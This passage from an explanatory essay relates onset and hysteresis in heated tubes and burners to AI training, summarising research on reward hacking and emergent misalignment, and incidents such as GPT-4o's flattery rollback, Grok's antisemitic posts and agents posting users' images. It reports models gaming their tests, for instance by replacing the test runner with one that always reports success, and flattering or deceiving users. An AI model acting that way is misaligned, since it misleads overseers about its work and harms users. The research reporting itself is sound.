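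Jose and Stastny then tracked the onset step by step in their own version. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, and told the model about possible hacks. In the runs that learned to hack, hacking rose to almost 100% over 24 training steps, and misalignment rose alongside it. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs that never learned to hack.

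Their curves average several runs, so they don't show how abrupt the change was in a single model. If each run switched suddenly but at a different step, the average would still rise gradually. The curves also plot change over training time, not over a control parameter such as the share of problems a model can hack.

Hacking can also spread quickly without a threshold. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, if hacks earn one point and honest attempts none, the share p of hacks changes as

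```
dp/dt = p(1 − p)
```

Each hack that earns a reward makes further hacks more likely, so the share of hacks rises along an S-shaped curve. If the rewards are then swapped, the share falls along the same kind of curve, but slowly at first, so someone who stopped early would think the hacking had become permanent. The share takes 4.7 units of time to fall from 99.9% to 90%, and only 2.2 more to reach 50%.

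Models that learn to reward hack don't always become broadly misaligned. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced the Anthropic study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) reports that those models hacked consistently but became misaligned only in some runs, with misalignment scores of about 4 to 12% in the clearest cases.

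Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b, which the institute had also used, and Kimi K2.5 on more varied tasks and found essentially no broad misalignment in either. GPT-OSS learned to hack its reward, for example by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reports success. When the researchers added a prompt calling reward hacking evil, the hacking decreased briefly and then returned, still without broad misalignment. Both models did become misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. The results may differ from those of the two earlier studies because the models in those studies were first taught about reward hacks, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered them during training.

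### What safety training removes

Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the hacks, safety training on diverse tasks using human feedback, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. But Dubiński and colleagues report that a model in the same study stayed misaligned in some contexts after later training with human feedback. The difference in results may be due to the breadth of the safety training.

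Inoculation prompting has had mixed results since. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with an inoculation prompt still hacked, but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. When Dubiński and colleagues tried the method in ordinary fine-tuning, the models passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was reduced but not eliminated when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

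Jose and Stastny also tested whether earlier training could protect a model. They first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers, and the model then spoke favourably of hacking, as intended. But after the same 24 steps of reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

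This is another case of path dependence, with at least two possible explanations. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment. The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner, usually within 10 to 15 steps, so it spent more of the 24 steps hacking. Comparing the models after the same number of steps since hacking began would help distinguish between these explanations.

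None of this shows whether the misalignment would fade if hacking were no longer rewarded. Jose and Stastny repaired their tasks so that the hacks no longer worked, but they used this version only on models that had not yet learned to hack. Training a hacking model on the repaired tasks would be a closer analogue to lowering the heater power in the Rijke tube.

### Why one direction can be easier

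*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why safety training may be easier to undo than to carry out. The paper uses the term elasticity for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return readily to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, its first and by far largest phase of training.

To compare the two directions, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and saved copies along the way. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward), and the later copy on the earlier copy's answers (backward). The loss was lower for the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The two directions used different texts, so part of the difference may only be because the earlier copy's answers were easier to predict.

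A second experiment doesn't depend on that comparison. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples most likely to cause this return are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have answered.

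Elasticity is different from hysteresis. Ji and colleagues compare a model to springs, but a stretched spring goes back when released, whereas a bistable system stays in the state it has reached. Their theorem can't account for path dependence, because it describes a model that has learned all its datasets together and depends on the sizes of those datasets but not their order.

Elasticity might also explain why GPT-4o recovered quickly from training on insecure code, if its earlier safety training used much more data than the harmful training did. But it doesn't explain why Vaugrante and colleagues' GPT-4.1 models recovered only partly.

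A training method can also be more effective in one direction than the other. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* compared several fine-tuning methods and found that the one that misaligned models most effectively was not the best at realigning them.

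## Deployed models restored to an earlier version

Further training often leaves some of the harmful behaviour in place. A company that still has the weights from before the change can load them again, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. In other cases, developers have reversed a bad change without altering the weights.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up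 and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

The new version complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. Staff then monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong.

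Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. The edit was a quick way to reduce much of the harm, but OpenAI gives no measurement of its effect. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

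None of this shows whether the flattery set in gradually or suddenly, because the accounts compare only one old version with one new version, and several things changed between them.

### Old instructions in a new place

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added outdated instructions to the text Grok received. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X. xAI said the cause was unrelated to the underlying language model.

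The company tested the instructions and identified three as responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, Grok tended to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

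Before Grok resumed posting, xAI deleted the added instructions and reworked the surrounding software. It is hard to tell how much the deletion achieved by itself, because xAI did not compare Grok's answers before and after in its explanation. CBS News also quotes an xAI statement that the company had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Such a filter could block hateful posts even if the model still wrote them.

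The three instructions may not have been the whole cause, either. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that line, which isn't among the three, was in place during xAI's tests, the three may have caused the harm only in combination with it.

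Grok's old output soon resurfaced in its answers through web search. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes xAI on his weblog as saying that its new model, Grok 4, searched the internet when someone asked for its surname, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and used it in its answer. xAI changed the instructions again to prevent this.

### Earlier text as state

Deleting an instruction can work at once because the weights don't change while people use the model. Apart from some randomness in word choice, each answer depends on the weights, the software that runs them and the text the model receives. That text normally includes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, which contains the model's earlier answers. The conversation therefore acts as a state, much as the hitch angle and the velocities do for the trailer. If a developer deletes a bad instruction, the answers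 the model gave under it remain in users' conversations and can influence later answers.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models did much worse when the details of a request emerged over several turns than when they received complete instructions at the start. The average drop in performance was 39% according to the abstract, but 35% according to a caption. The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less reliable, and they did not recover once they had gone wrong.

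A likely reason is that a model that wrongly guesses a missing detail then has to work from text containing its own mistake. The user can remove the mistake by starting a new conversation and giving all the details at once. This is a state reset, because the weights and the developer's instructions stay the same.

An early mistake can have a long effect without creating a second stable state. Suppose a wrong answer follows a right one 5% of the time, and a right answer follows a wrong one equally often. Ten answers later, the chance of a wrong answer is 67% if the first answer was wrong and 33% if it was right. After 50 answers, both chances are close to 50%. In a short conversation, this slow recovery would look the same as no recovery.

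It is uncertain how far the result still holds for the models of 2026. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance drops, but argue that the cause is the model misunderstanding what the user wants, not a lack of ability. A method based on this idea reduced the drop significantly in a variety of models, so the problem isn't a fixed property of language models. Their paper appeared in February 2026, before models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in July according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Newer models may recover better without any special method.

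A new conversation isn't always a fresh start, though. GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on past chats, uploaded files and a connected Gmail account, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*. Users can avoid this with a temporary chat, which neither uses nor updates memory. OpenAI found that memory had made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

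Replacing the model doesn't clear the conversation either. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. If the same happened during the GPT-4o rollback, the restored version would have continued conversations that already contained the withdrawn version's flattering answers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reversed three changes that had made its programming tool Claude Code worse. According to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the problem lay in the product around the models and did not affect developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

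On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the tool seemed frozen. After the change, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, with an even tighter limit on the text between steps. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When the company later ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the 16 April instruction on 20 April.

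The third change, on 26 March, affected the conversation itself. To save users money, Anthropic wanted to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug made the software delete it again at every turn after that. Older reasoning can trap a model in an early mistake, but it is also part of the model's record of the task. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself.

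After a session had been idle for an hour, this bug affected it for the rest of the session, even once the user had gone back to work. A session with the same weights and instructions but no such break ran normally. The fault persisted because nothing switched back a stored software setting. This resembles hysteresis, but it did not come from bistability.

### Why stored weights allow a reset

A developer can store an exact copy of a model's weights and reload it after something goes wrong, without knowing the cause. A bridge deck cracked by flutter cannot be restored this way. Reloading works whatever values the weights have reached, whereas whether a pulse stops an axon from firing depends on the axon's state when the pulse arrives.

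An axon above its Hopf point would start firing again after a reset, but a restored model's weights don't change until it is trained again. If OpenAI had trained the old GPT-4o again with the same reward signals, the flattery would probably have returned. OpenAI therefore also set out to revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving more importance to long-term satisfaction.

Developers can also return to an earlier stage of training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI has scrapped that model but will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The company plans to look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

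Restoring a model's old weights restores its old behaviour whether the change was gradual or sudden, and whether or not further training could have reversed it. A successful rollback therefore does not show which type of onset occurred, and the GPT-4o case is not evidence that flattery disappears when its cause is removed.

Old weights can stay useful for a long time. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it from the app on 13 February 2026. But reloading weights does not help when the fault is in the software that runs the model. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests after Anthropic upgraded that software, and Willison quotes the company's report that it went back to the earlier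 version.

### What a rollback can't undo

A developer can replace only the copies of a model that it controls. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for others to run and adapt on their own computers. If OpenAI found a fault in one of them, it could publish a corrected version, but everyone who had downloaded the old one would decide for themselves whether to switch.

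A rollback also doesn't reverse what a model has already done. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents, models that carry out tasks by using software themselves, had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites. Loading an older model would leave those images online. xAI had to remove Grok's antisemitic posts separately, and The Decoder found in *Grok praised Hitler and spread anti-Semitic memes following a recent update* that some were still accessible after others had gone.

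A model's output can also end up in the training data of its successors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a harmless but persistent example. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded a playful style in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention them more often. OpenAI then used the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which reinforced the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

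OpenAI retired the personality in March, and mentions of goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. They also appeared in GPT-5.5, because its training had begun before anyone spotted the problem. OpenAI then added an instruction never to talk about such creatures. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, so it could return if someone deleted the instruction. A rollback would remove the habit only if OpenAI restored weights from before the affected training, and the model would lose whatever else it had learned since.

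All these problems can grow while a fault goes unnoticed. OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025 within a week, after automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It took longer to correct an accidental cut in the thinking time of GPT-5.2 at the "Extended" setting. The speed of correction varied widely:

| Change | What the developer did | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
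| Old instructions added to Grok | switched the bot off | 16 hours |
| Faulty software for Claude Opus 4.1 | restored the earlier software | 56.5 hours |
| Word limits in Claude Code | removed the instruction | 4 days |
| Flattering version of GPT-4o | restored the earlier weights | about 5 days |
| New version of o4-mini | restored the earlier version | less than a week |
| Claude Code deleting its reasoning | fixed the bug | 15 days |
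| Shorter thinking time in GPT-5.2 | restored the earlier setting | 25 days |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | restored the earlier setting | 34 days |

Anthropic spent part of this time on the default effort setting, which it had lowered deliberately and first tried to make easier for users to see and change. The bug that deleted reasoning was hard to track down because it affected only sessions with a long break, and two unrelated internal experiments made it difficult to reproduce. At first, Anthropic could hardly distinguish the complaints about Claude Code from the usual variation in user feedback, whereas a chatbot that praises Hitler in public is much easier to notice. Anthropic now plans broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make its models less capable, to detect problems earlier.

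## How to tell which type a system has

To identify the type of onset, an investigator has to vary the control parameter, disturb the system or analyse its random fluctuations, because a rollback does not reveal it. Most of these methods come from work on heated tubes and burners.

### Tests around the onset

One test is to plot the squared amplitude against the control parameter just beyond onset. If the onset is supercritical, the square-root rule makes this plot a straight line that starts from zero at the Hopf point. In the amplitude equation with a = −1, the squared amplitude is 0.01 at μ = 0.01 and 0.02 at μ = 0.02. With a = 0.1, where the onset is subcritical, the values are 0.162 and 0.200, and a line through them has a value of about 0.12 at the Hopf point instead of zero.

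The hysteresis at a = 0.1 is only 0.0025 wide, so this test can identify a sudden onset that a coarse sweep would miss. It needs measurements close to the onset, because farther away higher-order terms bend the line. It also can't rule out a second, larger oscillation that a strong push would start.

Sweeping the parameter up and then down tests directly for hysteresis. If oscillation starts and stops at different parameter values however slowly the parameter moves, the system very probably has two stable states. If the values coincide, the hysteresis may still be too narrow to measure, or noise may be hiding it, as in the heated tube. A gap between the values doesn't prove that the bifurcation is subcritical, because a supercritical onset can be followed by a fold further along the curve, which also produces hysteresis.

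Disturbances of increasing size can separate these cases. The investigator holds the parameter below the Hopf point, pushes the system harder each time until the oscillation no longer dies out, and then repeats this closer to the Hopf point. If the onset is subcritical, the size of push needed shrinks to zero at the Hopf point. If the onset is supercritical but a separate large oscillation exists, the push needed stays finite. In the seventh-power equation with c = 2.2, it is still 0.80 at the Hopf point. (On the Bristol wing, a feedback controller measured this threshold without a series of pushes.)

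As in flutter tests, a successful push starts an oscillation that may do damage, and a small push can miss the danger.

The parameter also has to stay fixed while the disturbance dies out. In *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, Tony, Subarna and colleagues (2017) used a heated tube with its Hopf point at 827.8 W and its fold point 21% lower. At 13.5% below the Hopf point, they found a loudspeaker disturbance that died out. They then repeated the disturbance, switched the loudspeaker off and immediately raised the power to 7% below the Hopf point over about 0.3 seconds. The sound faded at first, then grew into the full tone.

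The amplitude equation with a = 1 shows how this happens. At μ = −0.2, a disturbance of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.526 and dies out. At μ = −0.05, the threshold is only 0.230. If μ rises from −0.2 to −0.05 quickly enough, the threshold falls below the disturbance before the disturbance has faded. Tony and colleagues calculated that μ must rise by at least 0.0128 per unit of time for this to happen.

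### Hysteresis from a moving parameter

If the control parameter changes continuously, the oscillation lags behind the parameter because it takes time to grow from the background noise on the way up and to fade on the way down. The curves for the upward and downward sweeps then differ even in a system that never has two stable states.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the supercritical equation with a = −1. Suppose that noise keeps the amplitude at 0.001 until the Hopf point, and that the investigator counts the oscillation as "on" when its amplitude exceeds 0.1:

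| Change in μ per unit of time | "On" when rising | "Off" when falling | Apparent hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.304 | −0.105 | 0.409 |
| 0.001 | 0.097 | −0.014 | 0.111 |
| 0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| held until settled | 0.010 | 0.010 | none |

At the fastest rate, the apparent hysteresis is wider than the real hysteresis of 0.25 in the subcritical equation with a = 1. The amplitude also seems to jump, because the stable cycle has already reached 0.55 when the oscillation passes 0.1 on the way up. Berglund (1999) likewise notes in *Dynamic bifurcations* that even with a feedback controller designed to make the onset supercritical, a jump can still occur if the parameter moves through the Hopf point.

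Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, found a related effect in a turbulent laboratory burner when they varied the proportion of methane to air. They first made a long recording at each of several fixed mixtures. At intermediate mixtures, turbulence made the burner switch back and forth between quiet and loud, so its typical behaviour did not depend on the direction from which the mixture was approached. When they changed the mixture continuously, the loud state began later, and the delay increased with the rate of change. Reversing the change produced a hysteresis loop. The burner does have two stable states, but the loop depended on the speed of the sweep as well as on the burner's properties.

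The delay can be large. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, used a heated tube with subcritical onset. When they held the power at each value until the tube settled, the tone started at about 600 W. When they raised the heater voltage continuously by 120 millivolts per second, it started at roughly 1,070 W. At faster rates, the tone started only after the power had reached its limit of 1,152 W and was being held there. Someone who stopped the test at the end of such a ramp would have wrongly concluded that the tube was safe at every power tested.

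The remedy is to sweep more slowly, or to change the parameter in steps and hold each value until the amplitude stops changing. In the table, a sweep a hundred times slower lowers the "on" value from 0.304 to 0.031. Slowing down helps here only because noise sets a minimum amplitude; without noise, the delay would remain, as Kuznetsov warned.

Several slow sweeps at different speeds are more informative than one. If the gap shrinks towards zero as the sweeps get slower, the movement of the parameter caused it. If it approaches a fixed width, there are two stable states. Theory predicts how the hysteresis loop depends on the sweep rate for some other bifurcations. For a standard system with two folds and no oscillation, Berglund shows that the loop's area exceeds its value for an infinitely slow sweep by an amount proportional to the sweep rate to the power ⅔. *Universality and Hysteresis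 in Slow Sweeping of Bifurcations* (2023) derives the shape and area of the loop for pitchfork and period-doubling bifurcations in systems that change in discrete steps, and suggests measuring how the area depends on the rate. Neither result applies directly to a Hopf bifurcation, but an experimenter can still compare sweeps at different rates.

Repeating the sweep with double the holding time is a simple check on a stepwise test. The switching points should barely move, although noise may bring them closer together.

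### When slower is not better

A slow sweep gives other conditions more time to change. In *Tipping in complex systems under fast variations of parameters*, Pavithran, Midhun and Sujith (2022) increased the airflow through a turbulent burner. This raised their control parameter, the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's momentum with its viscosity. When the Reynolds number rose by 42 per second over 200 seconds, the burner stayed quiet. When it rose over the same range by 106 per second, in 80 seconds, the burner began to oscillate violently, with pressures of about 8,000 pascals.

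Onset occurred only at rates above 60.3 per second, and it came earlier the faster the airflow rose. This is the opposite of the delay in the heated tube. The burner's walls heated up during each run and became much hotter in the slow runs. To see whether this mattered, the researchers cut off the fuel during an oscillation and found that the sound died away faster when the walls were hotter. In a slow run, the damping therefore had time to increase along with the driving. The researchers don't yet know why hotter walls increase the damping.

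Sweeping the airflow alone would have been misleading for this burner at any sweep speed, because two parameters were changing. One safeguard is to record other conditions that might drift, such as the wall temperature. Another is a control run that stays at one setting for as long as the whole sweep takes. If the system also ends up different after the control run, elapsed time may be the cause. Pollanen's test of β had no comparable run.

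### Slower recovery before the onset

All these tests require the oscillation to start, which can damage an engine or a bridge. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that appear beforehand. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches the point where its equilibrium loses stability.

This happens because a small disturbance below the Hopf point shrinks in proportion to exp(μt), where μ is the linear growth rate and is negative. Its amplitude halves every 0.693/|μ| units of time, which is about 7 units at μ = −0.1 and 69 at μ = −0.01. If noise keeps disturbing the system, the disturbances also accumulate more near the Hopf point, because each one lasts longer. To a first approximation, the average squared amplitude is proportional to 1/|μ|, so it is ten times larger at μ = −0.01 than at μ = −0.1.

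The cubic coefficient a does not appear in this calculation, so critical slowing down occurs in the same way before both types of Hopf bifurcation. It can indicate that the equilibrium is about to lose stability, but not whether the oscillation will start small. It also cannot indicate whether a strong push would start an oscillation, as one can start hunting in railway vehicles.

Pavithran and Sujith tested six possible warning signals on their heated tube, calculating each over a moving one-second window. Two of them, lag-1 autocorrelation and the Hurst exponent, worked at every rate. Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how well each pressure reading predicts the next one, a ten-thousandth of a second later. It was close to zero in the silent tube and approached 1 as the tone emerged. The Hurst exponent measures how the size of fluctuations depends on the length of the stretch examined. It lay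 between 0.2 and 0.5 in the silent tube and fell towards zero as the signal became regular. The variance, by contrast, rose steeply only when the tone did.

The warning time was shorter when the voltage rose faster. It was proportional to rate^−0.76 for the autocorrelation and rate^−0.84 for the Hurst exponent, so raising the voltage ten times as fast left only about 17% or 14% of the warning time, respectively. The warning still came at a power well below the one at which the tone started, but the power rose from one level to the other so quickly that an operator might not have time to react.

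These warning times also depend on the alarm threshold. Pavithran and Sujith chose an autocorrelation of 0.4, which is outside the range for their silent tube, and report that other thresholds gave a similar relation between rate and warning time. But the autocorrelation in the silent state depends partly on unrelated measurement noise. Their computer model gave too high an autocorrelation until they added such noise to its output. A threshold of 0.4 might therefore be useless in another machine, or even in the same tube with a better microphone.

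### Inferring the type from noise

A system's response to noise can reveal the type before onset if the noise is strong enough for the nonlinear terms to matter. Lee's 2020 doctoral thesis, *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics*, develops a method based on this idea, partly because finding an alarm threshold normally means running the system in the oscillating state, which is often unsafe.

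The thesis describes the system by an equation for a single oscillating quantity x, such as the sound pressure:

```
x″ − (ε + α₁x² + α₂x⁴ + α₃x⁶) x′ + x = noise
```

The coefficient ε is twice the growth rate of small disturbances, and α₁ has the same sign as the cubic coefficient a in the amplitude equation. (The full equation also has a term that shifts the frequency, but it does not affect the amplitudes.) Below the Hopf point, the noise keeps x fluctuating, and its amplitude A is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. If P is the probability density of each amplitude and d is the strength of the noise, then

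```
ln(P/A) = constant + (ε/2d) A² + (α₁/16d) A⁴ + …
```

For small fluctuations, a plot of ln(P/A) against A² is a straight line, which slopes downwards because ε is negative. The α₁ term bends the line. If large amplitudes are more common than the straight line predicts, α₁ is positive and the onset will be subcritical. If they are rarer, α₁ is negative and the onset will be supercritical. With weak noise, the amplitudes stay too small to show the bend, and Lee finds in simulations that the estimates are reliable only above a minimum noise level.

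Lee tried the method on an upright tube 860 mm long with a small gas flame inside. The control parameter was the distance of the flame from the top of the tube, as a fraction of the tube's length. A loudspeaker added noise at 16 strengths, with three eight-second recordings at each. Lee converted the loudspeaker's voltage into the noise strength d using a fitted formula in which d grows with the voltage to the power 1.92.

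The coefficient ε rose towards zero as the flame position changed. A linear extrapolation of this trend put the Hopf point at 0.269. In the experiment, the tube was silent at 0.267 and sounding at 0.273, so the prediction was correct to within the spacing of the measurements. The method also classified the onset as supercritical, which was consistent with the gradual rise of the tone.

This is a good result, but the extrapolation was short. The recordings went up to 0.267, less than 2 mm of flame position from the predicted onset. The model predicted loudness less accurately. It overestimated the loudness just beyond the onset, and further away it fitted well only after Lee had filtered out the overtones, which the equation does not describe well.

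The same method also predicted hysteresis in a jet of helium and air flowing into still air. The control parameter was the Reynolds number, and a hot wire measured the speed of the jet. Under one set of conditions, the sweep showed clear hysteresis, with onset at 787 and the fold at 757. From measurements between 738 and 755, all below the fold, the model predicted onset at 790 and the fold at 758. Including the background noise changed the predicted onset to 782.

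Under the other conditions, the jet started and stopped oscillating at the same value, 592, which looked supercritical. But the fitted α₁ was positive, and the model predicted a subcritical onset at 606 with a fold at 588. Lee points out that the measured amplitude jumped at the onset, and suggests that the onset and fold are too close together to distinguish and that background noise narrows the gap further. With that noise included, the model's predicted onset was exactly 592.

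The jump supports Lee's interpretation, but the predicted positions are less convincing. One of the measurements used for the fit was taken at 590.3, above the model's fold point, so if the model is right, that measurement came from outside the range where only the steady jet is stable.

The method also depends on knowing what kind of noise the system receives. The formula for ln(P/A) assumes that the noise consists of many small, independent pushes. Occasional large jolts would also make large amplitudes more common, and could make a supercritical system look subcritical. In *Rate-dependent tipping and early warning in a thermoacoustic system*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues simulated such jolts in a similar equation with a moving parameter, and the loud state began earlier than with ordinary noise. In a turbulent burner, where a loudspeaker is hard to calibrate against the background, Lee used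 the burner's own turbulence as the noise source, but the noise strength then has to be estimated from the same recording as the other coefficients.

A further assumption is that one oscillation dominates, so that a single quantity measured at one place describes the whole system. This was reasonable for the tube, where the main tone was more than 100 times stronger than the next strongest one just after onset. It would be risky for a system in which several modes interact, or in which nobody measures an important variable, such as the trailer's pitching.

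A neural network trained to recognise approaching bifurcations would face the same limits. It could learn to tell a Hopf bifurcation from a jump between steady states, because fluctuations before a Hopf point are rhythmic and those before a steady-state jump normally aren't. But if the noise is weak, the fluctuations before supercritical and subcritical Hopf points are practically identical, so training can't teach the network to tell them apart. With stronger noise, the network could learn to detect the bend that Lee's method measures, provided that its training examples included both types, labelled separately.
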